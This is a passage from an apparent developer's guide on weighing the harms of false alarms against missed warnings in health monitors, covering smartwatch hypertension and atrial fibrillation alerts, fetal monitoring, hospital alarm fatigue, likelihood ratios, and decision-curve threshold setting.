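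That estimate may be too high, because some of the women who didn't return were probably having mammograms elsewhere. In the Netherlands, 81.2% of women returned to screening after a false-positive referral, or 91.3% counting those who had follow-up mammograms in a clinic (*Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*). Losing even a few of these women matters, because their risk of breast cancer over the next ten years is higher than that of women who never had a false positive. A watch owner who turns off notifications after a false alarm is in a similar position.

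### Anxiety and extra appointments among watch wearers

There is much less evidence on watches. In the MIPACT study, researchers gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adults and asked them to report any irregular heart rate notifications. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes 86 people who received one. The researchers assessed 76 of them, and 32 (42%) reported anxiety about the notification. Of the 59 who sent in an ECG from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm. Some of their notifications may still have been correct, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes. The 42% figure doesn't show how bad the anxiety was or how long it lasted.

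Many wearers see a doctor about the notification. Wyatt, Poole and colleagues reviewed the records of 264 Mayo Clinic patients who had reported an abnormal pulse reading from their watch (*Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse detected using Apple Watch*, 2020). Only 30 (11.4%) received a heart or circulation diagnosis that called for action.

People who already know they have atrial fibrillation may react more strongly. Rosman, Lampert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 172 such patients for *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*. About one in five of the wearable users reported intense anxiety in response to irregular rhythm notifications. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared patients with and without wearables in a matched group of 16,320. Over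 90 days, the wearable users used more health care, particularly ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm, but their pulse rates were no better controlled. The wearables may have prompted the extra care, but people who buy one to track their heart may be keener on treatment anyway.

*Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* reports that, among stroke survivors given smartwatches to look for atrial fibrillation, changes in anxiety were similar in those who had owned a smart device before and those who had not. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the technology does not make anxiety worse. Since both groups wore a watch, the comparison can't show whether the watch itself causes anxiety.

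### Treatment that the patient did not need

The harm can be much greater when an alarm leads straight to major treatment, as it can in childbirth. In electronic fetal monitoring, sensors record the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions throughout labour, and staff look for patterns that suggest the baby is short of oxygen. If they see one, they may deliver the baby quickly by caesarean, forceps or suction. In the older method, intermittent listening, a midwife or nurse checks the heartbeat at set intervals.

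Hospitals adopted continuous monitoring widely in the 1970s. It became controversial in the 1980s, when researchers showed that it predicted babies' condition at birth poorly, according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a later trial. By then, researchers had begun to compare the two methods in randomised trials, which eventually included more than 37,000 women. Alfirevic and Devane pooled the results in a Cochrane review, a systematic review with strict methods. The table combines figures from two versions of the review, as reported in *Reducing stillbirths* and *Need for more evidence in the prevention and management of perinatal asphyxia*.

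| Outcome | With continuous monitoring, compared with intermittent listening | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 63% more | 29% to 107% more |
| Forceps or suction delivery | 15% more | 1% to 33% more |
| Newborn seizures | 50% fewer | 20% to 69% fewer |
| Cerebral palsy | 74% more | 3% fewer to 211% more |
| Deaths around the time of birth | 14% fewer | 41% fewer to 23% more |

Caesareans are much more common than seizures in newborns, so these percentages represent very different numbers of cases. Suppose that 1,000 labours with intermittent listening led to 50 caesareans, and that three of the 1,000 babies had seizures. Continuous monitoring would then add about 32 caesareans and prevent seizures in one or two babies.

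The main dispute is over how much those seizures matter. A newborn seizure can be a sign of brain damage, so halving the number should eventually mean fewer disabled children. The trials found no such reduction, but only two of them, with 13,252 babies in total, reported on cerebral palsy, which is rare, and one of the two enrolled only very premature babies. The effect on deaths is also open to argument. A separate pooled analysis, which the later trial's protocol cites, counted only deaths that doctors attributed to lack of oxygen during labour, and found that continuous monitoring cut the odds of such deaths by 58%. But the plausible range is 2% to 83%, and deciding why a baby died involves judgement. The figure for all deaths is safer to rely on, and it shows no clear difference.

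The extra caesareans are easier to explain, because most abnormal heart-rate patterns have a low positive predictive value for acid in the baby's blood, a sign of oxygen shortage (*Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*). The value is even lower for cerebral palsy. In *Uncertain Value of Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Predicting Cerebral Palsy*, Nelson, Dambrosia and colleagues (1996) looked at babies of normal birth weight with the heart-rate patterns most closely linked to the condition. Only 0.19% of them had it. If doctors had performed a caesarean for every such pattern, they would have operated about 500 times for each child with cerebral palsy, and might still not have prevented it.

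Better pattern recognition has not solved the problem so far. The INFANT trial tested software that analysed fetal heart-rate recordings and alerted staff to abnormal patterns. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour* (INFANT Collaborative Group, 2017) covers about 46,000 women who all had continuous monitoring, half of them with the software. With or without the software, 0.7% of the babies had a poor outcome.

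Most monitors leave time for a second test, such as a cuff reading or an ECG, and a reliable second test limits the harm of a false alarm. There is little time for one during labour, and in the trials, adding a test of the baby's blood appeared to make no difference to outcomes. Sepsis falls in between, since doctors may start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive.

### What too many alarms do to staff

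Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly to alarms, or not at all, after many that needed no action. The best-known count comes from five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted every alarm from 77 beds during March 2013 and found 2,558,760 among 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

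Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Those figures are more than a decade old, but recent ones are no better. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments (*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, 2025). At the two busier sites, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. About 85% of the alarms were technical, for faults such as a loose sensor. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were false.

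*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from 49 babies in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Half of the blood-oxygen readings were outside the alarm limits, mostly above the upper limit of 96%. That limit is meant to protect babies on extra oxygen from getting too much. Under the study protocol, staff were supposed to switch it off for the other babies, but they did not always do so. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cites recent estimates that up to 94% of intensive-care alarms need no action, compared with 72–99% in older studies.

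Counting alarms does not show whether they slow nurses' responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, and counted that patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours. The times below are averages from a statistical model.

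| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw ward data, nurses answered half of the new alarms within 8.3 minutes after 80 or more such alarms, slightly faster than after only a few. But a quarter of the new alarms went unanswered for almost an hour, compared with about 18 minutes after only a few. The average therefore understates the danger, which lies in the occasional very long delay. The study was small, with only 58 alarms in the group with 80 or more earlier alarms, and the researchers could not adjust for workload or for how ill the children were.

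### Tired staff and staff who have learned what to ignore

A nurse may respond slowly to an alarm because noise and interruptions have worn them out and they no longer notice it. Or they may notice it but finish another task first because they know that alarms of that kind are almost always wrong. The second response is rational, and asking staff to be more vigilant will not change it.

The hospital's next study was larger, covering 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children, and its results point mostly towards rational discounting. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. If each check took two minutes, checking them all would take nearly eight hours for each alarm that needed a response.

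In a study at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the number of recent non-actionable alarms made no difference to nurses' response times, but the type of alarm did. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). They also responded about twice as fast if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action. They responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and the hospital's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

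Responses also became a little slower with each hour of a shift, which suggests tiredness. Nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes to respond and the others took 8.8. The more experienced nurses may have been worn down, or they may have learned which alarms to ignore. The evidence from the Swedish emergency departments is also mixed. Staff there confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the milder ones in 132. When the departments were noisier, confirmation of the milder alarms slowed much more than confirmation of the most severe ones. But one nurse compared the situation to "the boy who cried wolf", and some staff thought that frequent alarms delayed their responses.

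In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a task interrupted by alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Students who did this with the least reliable alarms also ignored many real ones, because they couldn't tell which alarms were real.

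Prescribing software shows a warning when, for example, a doctor orders a drug to which the patient is allergic. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reports override rates of 49% to 96% in earlier studies. Doctors are right to override useless warnings, so an override rate alone doesn't show how many of the decisions were dangerous. It therefore doesn't prove alarm fatigue, although people often cite it as proof. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), doctors overrode 52.6% of alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

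The remedy depends on why staff respond slowly to alarms or ignore them. Quieter rooms, shorter shifts and fewer alarms may help tired staff. Staff who discount alarms will respond faster only if the alarms are right more often or the important ones are easy to recognise. The harm to a patient whose real alarm gets no response is the same in either case, so developers should count it among the harms of false alarms.

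### What a missed warning costs

The harm of a missed warning is only the part of the disease's harm that an earlier response would have prevented, which can range from none to the patient's death.

The harm from delay is clearest in cardiac arrest. *Delayed Time to Defibrillation after In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2008) covers 6,789 hospital patients who needed an electric shock to restart a normal rhythm. Of those who waited more than two minutes, 22.2% survived to leave hospital, compared with 39.3% of the others. Sepsis allows more time, but *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) found, among 49,331 patients, that the odds of dying in hospital rose by 4% for each hour that the initial treatment took to complete. Both studies are observational, and patients who wait longer may differ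 in other ways, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

To estimate the total harm, a developer also needs to know how many warnings the monitor misses, and published figures can overstate its accuracy. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies and found a sensitivity of 95%, which suggests that watches miss one case in 20. But many of the studies recruited heart patients and compared a short watch recording with a hospital ECG taken at about the same time. In everyday use, a watch also misses episodes that occur between its checks. In several of the studies, a fifth or more of the recordings were of poor quality.

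In principle, people who receive no warning are no worse off than if they had no monitor, unless they ignore symptoms or skip a check-up because the monitor raised no alarm. This is called false reassurance, and there is little good evidence on how common it is. *False-negative results in screening programmes* (Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues, 2000) concluded that a false negative result could delay the diagnosis of breast or cervical cancer, but found little research on its psychological effects.

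A false alarm can also make people slower to seek help for later symptoms. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people whose earlier symptoms had turned out not to be cancer. Some later delayed seeking help for new symptoms because the all-clear had reassured them or because they did not want to seem to be wasting the doctor's time. A watch wearer whose first notification was a false alarm might delay acting on a second one for the same reasons.

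In the worst hospital cases, the monitor detected the problem and nobody responded. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Staff also turn alarms off, sometimes for good reasons. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* lists ignoring alarms and inappropriately turning them off among the consequences of too many false alarms.

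Nobody knows how often patients die this way. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died (*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, 2013). Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number is almost certainly higher. Some of the 98 may have had other causes, such as faulty equipment or alarms that sounded out of staff's earshot.

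### Which harms are measured and which are guesses

Researchers have measured harms that leave a record, such as a biopsy or a caesarean, much better than harms that don't. A developer who counts only the well-measured harms will treat the others as zero.

| Harm | Quality of the evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls and biopsies after a false-positive mammogram | Strong, from millions of records | How far the rates apply to other kinds of alarm |
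| Distress after a false-positive mammogram | Good for the first three years | Whether any harm lasts longer |
| Avoiding later screening | Fairly good, but observational | How many women went elsewhere |
| Anxiety from watch notifications | Weak | How severe it is, how long it lasts and how much the watch causes |
| Caesareans after fetal monitoring | Randomised trials, though reviewers rate the certainty as low | The size of the effect in today's maternity units |
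| Number of bedside alarms | Strong | How many are false at any particular hospital |
| Slower responses after many alarms | Mixed, from small studies | How much is tiredness and how much is rational discounting |
| Delayed treatment | Good for cardiac arrest, weaker for sepsis | The effect of delay in slower diseases |
| False reassurance | Weak | How often it happens and whom it harms |
| Deaths after ignored or disabled alarms | Individual reports only | The rate |

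Developers can fill some of these gaps themselves at little cost. Before launch, they can ask everyone who receives an alarm in a pilot study how anxious they were that day and a month later, which tests and appointments followed, and whether they have since turned the alarm off. They can ask wearers who received no alarm the same questions for comparison, which may also reveal people who had symptoms but decided not to see a doctor because the watch had not raised an alarm.

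## Working out how often an alarm will be right

The total harm from a monitor's errors depends on how often it makes them, which varies between groups of wearers. Sensitivity and specificity describe how a monitor performs on people whose condition is already known. A wearer instead knows whether there was an alarm and wants to know whether they have the condition, and working that out also requires the base rate.

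### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in people with the condition and in people without it. A monitor has two such ratios, one for an alarm and one for silence:

- Alarm: sensitivity ÷ (100% − specificity)
- Silence: (100% − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A result with a ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and one with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged. In the earlier example of 10,000 wearers, 90% of people with the condition and 5% of the others got an alarm, so the ratio for an alarm is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. The ratio for silence is 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.11.

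Bayes' rule gives the new probability once the result is known. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds before the result come from the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, they are 1 ÷ 99, or about 0.01, and an alarm raises them to about 0.18. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability, so 0.18 ÷ 1.18 gives 15%, the same answer as counting the alarms. Using odds keeps the monitor's ratio separate from the base rate among the people wearing it, so anyone can change one and keep the other. If 10% of wearers had the condition, the same alarm would be right 67% of the time.

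### What Apple's validation study measured

For its hypertension feature, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, including some at higher risk because of past readings or other factors. They wore a watch for at least 12 hours a day for 30 days and measured their blood pressure every morning and night with an arm cuff. Anyone whose cuff readings averaged 130/80 or higher counted as having hypertension. The analysis covers the 1,863 people who supplied enough data.

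| Average cuff reading at home | People | People who got an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120 and below 80) | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (120–129 and below 80) | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134 or 80–84) | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

In the bottom two rows, 241 of 585 people with hypertension got an alarm, a sensitivity of 41.2%. In the top two, 1,179 of 1,278 people without hypertension got no alarm, a specificity of 92.3%. Among people with elevated pressure alone, specificity was only 82.8%. The AAFP summary prints 214 instead of 241, but 214 of 585 would be 36.6%, so the digits must have been swapped.

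The likelihood ratio for an alarm is therefore 41.2 ÷ 7.7, or 5.35, and the ratio for silence is 58.8 ÷ 92.3, or 0.64. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) calls this moderate evidence to rule hypertension in and weak evidence to rule it out.

In this study 241 of the 340 alarms were right, or 71%, but that figure depends on where doctors set the threshold for hypertension. More than half of the false alarms went to people with elevated pressure, and Apple argues that these people may benefit from talking to a doctor anyway. That is reasonable, but 90 of the correct alarms also went to people close to the threshold, who had stage 1 hypertension and were only just over it. If only stage 2 counted as hypertension, 44% of the same alarms would be right.

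### The same alarm in different groups

In Apple's analysis, 31.4% of people had hypertension. Apple had deliberately recruited some people at raised risk, so the rate among the public may differ. Cohen, Addo, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) therefore took base rates from a national health survey in their *JAMA* research letter, *Impact of a Smartwatch Hypertension Notification Feature for Population Screening*. They used 3,983 survey participants who would be eligible for the feature, representing 127 million American adults, according to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*.

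They estimated that 69.1% of alarms would be right, with a plausible range of 63.3% to 74.9%, and that 79% of people who got no alarm would not have hypertension. Those figures imply a base rate of about 30%, which is close to the rate in Apple's sample. If all 127 million people used the feature for one 30-day period, about 15 million would get a correct alarm and 7 million a false one. Another 22 million would have hypertension and get no alarm.

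The average doesn't show the large differences between groups. The table gives the probability of hypertension in four groups, using figures from University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability*.

| Group | Before any result | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
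| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

For people aged 60 and over, the base rate is 45%, so the odds before an alarm are 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. An alarm multiplies those odds by 5.35, giving 4.4, which means an 81% chance that the alarm is right. For someone under 30, the same alarm is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The FDA compared Apple's feature with Viz HCM, hospital software that checks ECGs for a much rarer condition, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickening of the heart muscle). Viz HCM has a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%, so its likelihood ratio for an alarm is about 76. But with a base rate of one in 500, only about 14% of its alarms are right.

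### What a silent watch means

If a wearer aged 60 or over gets no notification, their odds of having undiagnosed hypertension fall from 0.82 to 0.52 (0.82 × 0.64), which is a probability of 34%. In a group of 1,000 such people, 450 have undiagnosed hypertension, and the watch notifies about 185 of them and misses 265. Of the 550 without it, about 42 get a false alarm and 508 get none. So 773 people get no notification, and 265 of them have hypertension.

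Silence is least reassuring in the group where an alarm is most likely to be right, because hypertension is most common there. A 62-year-old whose watch has stayed silent is still more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a 25-year-old who doesn't own a watch.

Some patients assume their blood pressure is fine because their watch hasn't alerted them. Cohen, who treats people with high blood pressure, told Healthcare Brew that several had responded to their diagnosis with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" (*Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say*). Her co-author Adam Bress raised the same concern with HCPLive. Neither her anecdotes nor his concern shows how often people skip a blood pressure check because they got no alert.

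The harm depends on what those people would have done without the watch. A silent watch does no harm to people who never have their blood pressure measured, and the 185 correct alarms are a clear gain for them. People who have a check every year gain less. Healthcare Brew cites a 2023 study in which careful measurements in a doctor's office identified 71% of people with undiagnosed hypertension. If the watch and the check miss people independently, a yearly check would find about 131 of the 185 anyway, so the watch adds 54 diagnoses at most. The check would also find about 188 of the 265 people the watch missed. If more than 29% of those 188 skipped the check because their watch was silent, the watch would reduce the total number of diagnoses.

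Apple warns users during setup that some people with hypertension will get no notification, and it repeats the warning on its support page: "Not all people with hypertension receive a notification." Neither warning gives a number, and a reader could easily take "not all" to mean "nearly all", when the feature missed 59% of cases in Apple's own study. Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, approved the feature on condition that Apple work with medical societies to make sure users and doctors understand it, according to the PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026).

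If a watch is silent because it had too little data, the probability stays at the base rate. The PMDA table, whose counts differ slightly from Apple's, lists 83 of 1,942 participants with too little data, although all participants were told to wear the watch for 12 hours a day. The share is probably higher among ordinary owners. American guidelines recommend a blood pressure check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors, and a silent watch is not a reason to postpone these checks.

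### Why accuracy itself shifts between groups

Cohen and colleagues varied the base rate between groups but kept the monitor's accuracy fixed. We can tell because the same two ratios, 5.35 and 0.64, reproduce all their figures to within a percentage point. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups.

Sensitivity depends partly on the mix of mild and severe cases. Apple's feature notified 29.6% of people with stage 1 hypertension and 53.7% of those with stage 2. Overall sensitivity would be about 34% if four out of five cases were stage 1, and about 49% if four out of five were stage 2. Specificity also depends on how many healthy people are close to the threshold for hypertension. About a quarter of Apple's participants without hypertension had elevated pressure. If half of them had, specificity would fall to 89%, and the likelihood ratio for an alarm would drop from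 5.35 to about 3.8 even with sensitivity unchanged.

Sensitivity also varies with age and body weight. After adjustment for blood pressure and other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85), according to the FDA summary. In people with a body mass index of 30 or less, it was 0.67 times that in heavier people. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or stiffer, higher-risk blood vessels, but its study did not test this.

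Specificity shows the opposite pattern and is 1.09 times higher in people under 60. If it is 94% in younger people, it is about 86% in older ones, so the share of healthy people who get a false alarm rises from 6% to 14%.

These differences change the answer slightly for people aged 60 and over. If they made up a third of Apple's participants with hypertension and a quarter of those without it, the FDA's ratios imply a sensitivity of about 52% and a specificity of about 86% in this age group. An alarm would then raise the probability of hypertension from 45% to about 76%, instead of 81%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 31%, instead of 34%. This correction is rough because Apple published ratios between groups, not the percentages for each group.

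The subgroup results have other limits. Apple planned the comparisons in advance but did not design the study to test them, and some groups were small. In the FDA summary, adjusted sensitivity was 1.42 times as high in non-Asian participants as in Asian participants, with a range from 0.86 to 2.35, although Apple concludes that accuracy was "on par" after adjustment. About 200 of the people analysed were Asian, and only those with hypertension count towards sensitivity, so the study can't rule out a large gap. Sensitivity was also 1.41 times as high in Hispanic participants as in others, with a range from 1.07 to 1.88, which excludes equality. Apple says it found no meaningful differences by sex, race or skin tone, but does not mention ethnicity in that statement. With eight comparisons, one such result could be chance. If the difference is real, the 63% in the table for Hispanic adults is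 too low.

The people who buy a monitor differ from the population that a survey represents. *Feasibility, credence, and usefulness of out-of-office cuffless blood pressure monitoring using smartwatch* surveyed 1,071 Samsung Galaxy Watch users, of whom only 2% were over 70. About 40% said they had hypertension, so a feature like Apple's would exclude them. *Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults* found more owners of Huawei's blood pressure watch in the richer south and east of China. If Apple Watch owners are younger and healthier than other eligible adults, fewer than 69% of their alarms will be right. With a base rate of 20%, for example, 57% would be right.

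### A procedure for any monitor

The same calculation works for any monitor with published accuracy figures, and it takes a few minutes.

1. Find the sensitivity and specificity, counted per person, and check the percentages against the raw counts. Note how the study defined the condition, how long it monitored people, and which version of the software it used. Apple's figures date from 2025, and Christoffel (2026), in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, reported that the FDA was reviewing an upgrade.
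2. Calculate the two likelihood ratios. If the study reports accuracy for people like the intended wearers, use those figures.
3. Find the base rate among people who will use the monitor and don't already have a diagnosis. About half of American adults have hypertension, but using 50% for Apple's feature would be a mistake, because most of them already know and are not eligible.
4. Convert the base rate to odds, multiply by each ratio, and convert back. Do this once per monitoring period. A second silent month does not justify multiplying by 0.64 again, because the watch will probably miss many of the same people.
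5. Repeat the calculation with the least and most favourable plausible values. For Apple's feature in people aged 60 and over, the ends of the ranges for sensitivity and specificity give 76% and 85% after an alarm.
6. Write the result as numbers of people out of 1,000, including those who have the condition and get no alarm.

Follow-up studies of real alarms, where they exist, are a good check on the result. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* covers 3,820 older Japanese adults with hypertension who used a home ECG device for three months. The device notified 1,700 of them of possible atrial fibrillation, and doctors who read the recordings confirmed it in 220, or 13%. Of the people without confirmed atrial fibrillation, 41% got a false alarm. Even if the device missed no cases, its likelihood ratio over the three months would be only 2.4. A buyer using an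 accuracy figure for a single recording would have expected far fewer false alarms.

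## Setting the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms

Whether a monitor should raise an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, how much good a correct alarm does and how much harm a false one does. A 5% chance that somebody's heart has stopped is reason enough to call an ambulance, but few people would want surgery for a 5% chance of a tumour. Someone has to judge the good and the harm, and a short formula then converts those judgements into a threshold.

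### The risk at which acting is worthwhile

Let B be the benefit of acting on an alarm when the person has the condition, and H the harm of acting when they don't, both compared with doing nothing. If the person's risk is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If a false alarm does one twentieth as much harm as a correct alarm does good, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The odds at the threshold are H ÷ B, here 1 to 20. Because a missed warning loses the benefit B, this ratio also means that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

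The formula comes from Pauker and Kassirer, two American doctors. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of testing before treating, which gives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and act on the result. Most monitor alarms are meant to prompt a test, such as a cuff reading or an ECG, so the lower threshold is usually the relevant one. H is then the trouble of a needless test plus the harm of any treatment that follows from a wrong result. B is the benefit of treatment, reduced by the chance that the test misses the condition.

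B also has to be an average over everyone who gets a correct alarm, including people who are overdiagnosed. If a third of the people who get a correct alarm gain nothing from the diagnosis, B falls by a third, and the threshold probability in the example rises from 4.8% to 7%. It rises further if treatment harms them.

The share of alarms that are right can be well above the threshold probability because it averages in people with very high scores. In the example of 10,000 wearers, 15% of alarms were right at the middle threshold. But moving from the higher threshold to the middle one added 20 true alarms and 396 false ones, so only 4.8% of those 416 people had the condition. Most of them had a risk well below 10%, but a developer who wanted to alert people with a risk of 10% or more might see the 15% and wrongly conclude that the middle threshold was fine.

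### Why the risk score has to be calibrated

The formula works only if the score matches people's real risk, which a good area under the curve doesn't guarantee. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. Every patient keeps the same rank, so the area under the curve stays the same. But a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4%, and he turns down a biopsy he would have wanted.

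Real models have similar faults. Nam and colleagues compared two models in men with raised PSA, the blood protein used in prostate screening. The Sunnybrook model was better at ranking men by risk, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 against 0.61, but it was somewhat miscalibrated, according to *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*. Vickers and colleagues add that one model in Nam's study did worse than offering every man a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

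A developer can set a threshold even if the raw score is not a probability. They can group people into narrow bands by score, find the share in each band who have the condition, and set the cutoff at the band where that share reaches the threshold probability. Apple's hypertension feature would need this check, because an average of one-minute scores over 30 days can't be read as a probability until someone compares it with cuff readings. The developer should repeat the check for any new group of wearers, since a score calibrated where 30% of people have the condition will probably overstate the risk where 10% do.

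### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit applies the same weighing to a whole group:

Net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × H ÷ B) ÷ number of people monitored

Multiplying the number of false alarms by H ÷ B converts them into the same unit as true alarms. At the middle threshold, the 10,000 wearers received 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. If a false alarm does one twentieth as much harm as a true alarm does good, the 495 false alarms cancel out about 25 true ones. That leaves 65 true alarms, or 0.0065 per wearer. The monitor is as useful as one that found 65 people with the condition and never raised a false alarm.

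If a false alarm does one fifth as much harm as a true alarm does good, the false alarms cancel out the benefit of 99 true ones. Net benefit is then about −0.0009 per person, so the wearers would be better off with no monitor than with this threshold. The table shows that they could still benefit from the same monitor with a higher threshold. Net benefit is given in true alarms per 10,000 wearers, and it is zero in every row for having no monitor.

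| One miss is as bad as | Threshold probability | Lower threshold | Middle threshold | Higher threshold | Alarm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 16.7% | −200 | −9 | 50 | −1,880 |
| 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 23 | 65 | 65 | −395 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 82 | 85 | 69 | 0 |
| 200 false alarms | 0.5% | 90 | 88 | 70 | 51 |

At 20 to 1, the middle and higher thresholds are almost tied, so a developer who can't tell whether the true ratio is 15 or 25 loses little by choosing the wrong one of the two thresholds. The lower threshold would be much worse at any of those ratios.

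Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold probability, so that readers who weigh the harms differently can each read the graph at their own threshold. The graph also has a line for acting on everyone and a line for acting on no one, because a monitor that can't beat both is useless. In an example from the guide by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with raised PSA have high-grade cancer, and a hypothetical model predicts which ones. The model has a higher net benefit than biopsying every man unless the threshold probability is below 2% or 3%. At a threshold probability of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers.

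The harms of misses and false alarms determine which threshold probabilities are reasonable. Once that range is set, the curve can show whether the model helps within it. Researchers sometimes instead recommend the threshold where the curve shows their model doing best, which the guide calls a fundamental misunderstanding.

Net benefit leaves out the burden of the monitor itself, such as its price or the surgery to implant it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people it would be worth testing, with a perfect test, to find one case. If the answer for a watch is 1,000, the developer subtracts one true alarm per 1,000 wearers, which reduces the 65 in the example to 55.

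### What the usual statistical rules assume

Many developers choose a threshold with a statistical rule and never mention harms. Each rule still implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, which may be a ratio nobody would defend.

A common rule is to choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This also maximises Youden's index, which is that sum minus one. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats the two kinds of error as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only if half the people have the condition. At a base rate of p, the rule gives one miss the same weight as (1 − p) ÷ p false alarms, which is three false alarms at a base rate of 25% and 99 at 1%. At 75%, one false alarm has the same weight as three misses.

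This happens because the index compares the share of ill people who get an alarm with the share of healthy people who do. When only 100 of 10,000 wearers are ill, each ill wearer makes up 1% of the ill group, while each healthy wearer makes up about 0.01% of the healthy group. Under this rule, a monitor raises an alarm for anybody whose risk is above average. In the table, this leads to the middle threshold, the same result as in the row for 99 false alarms.

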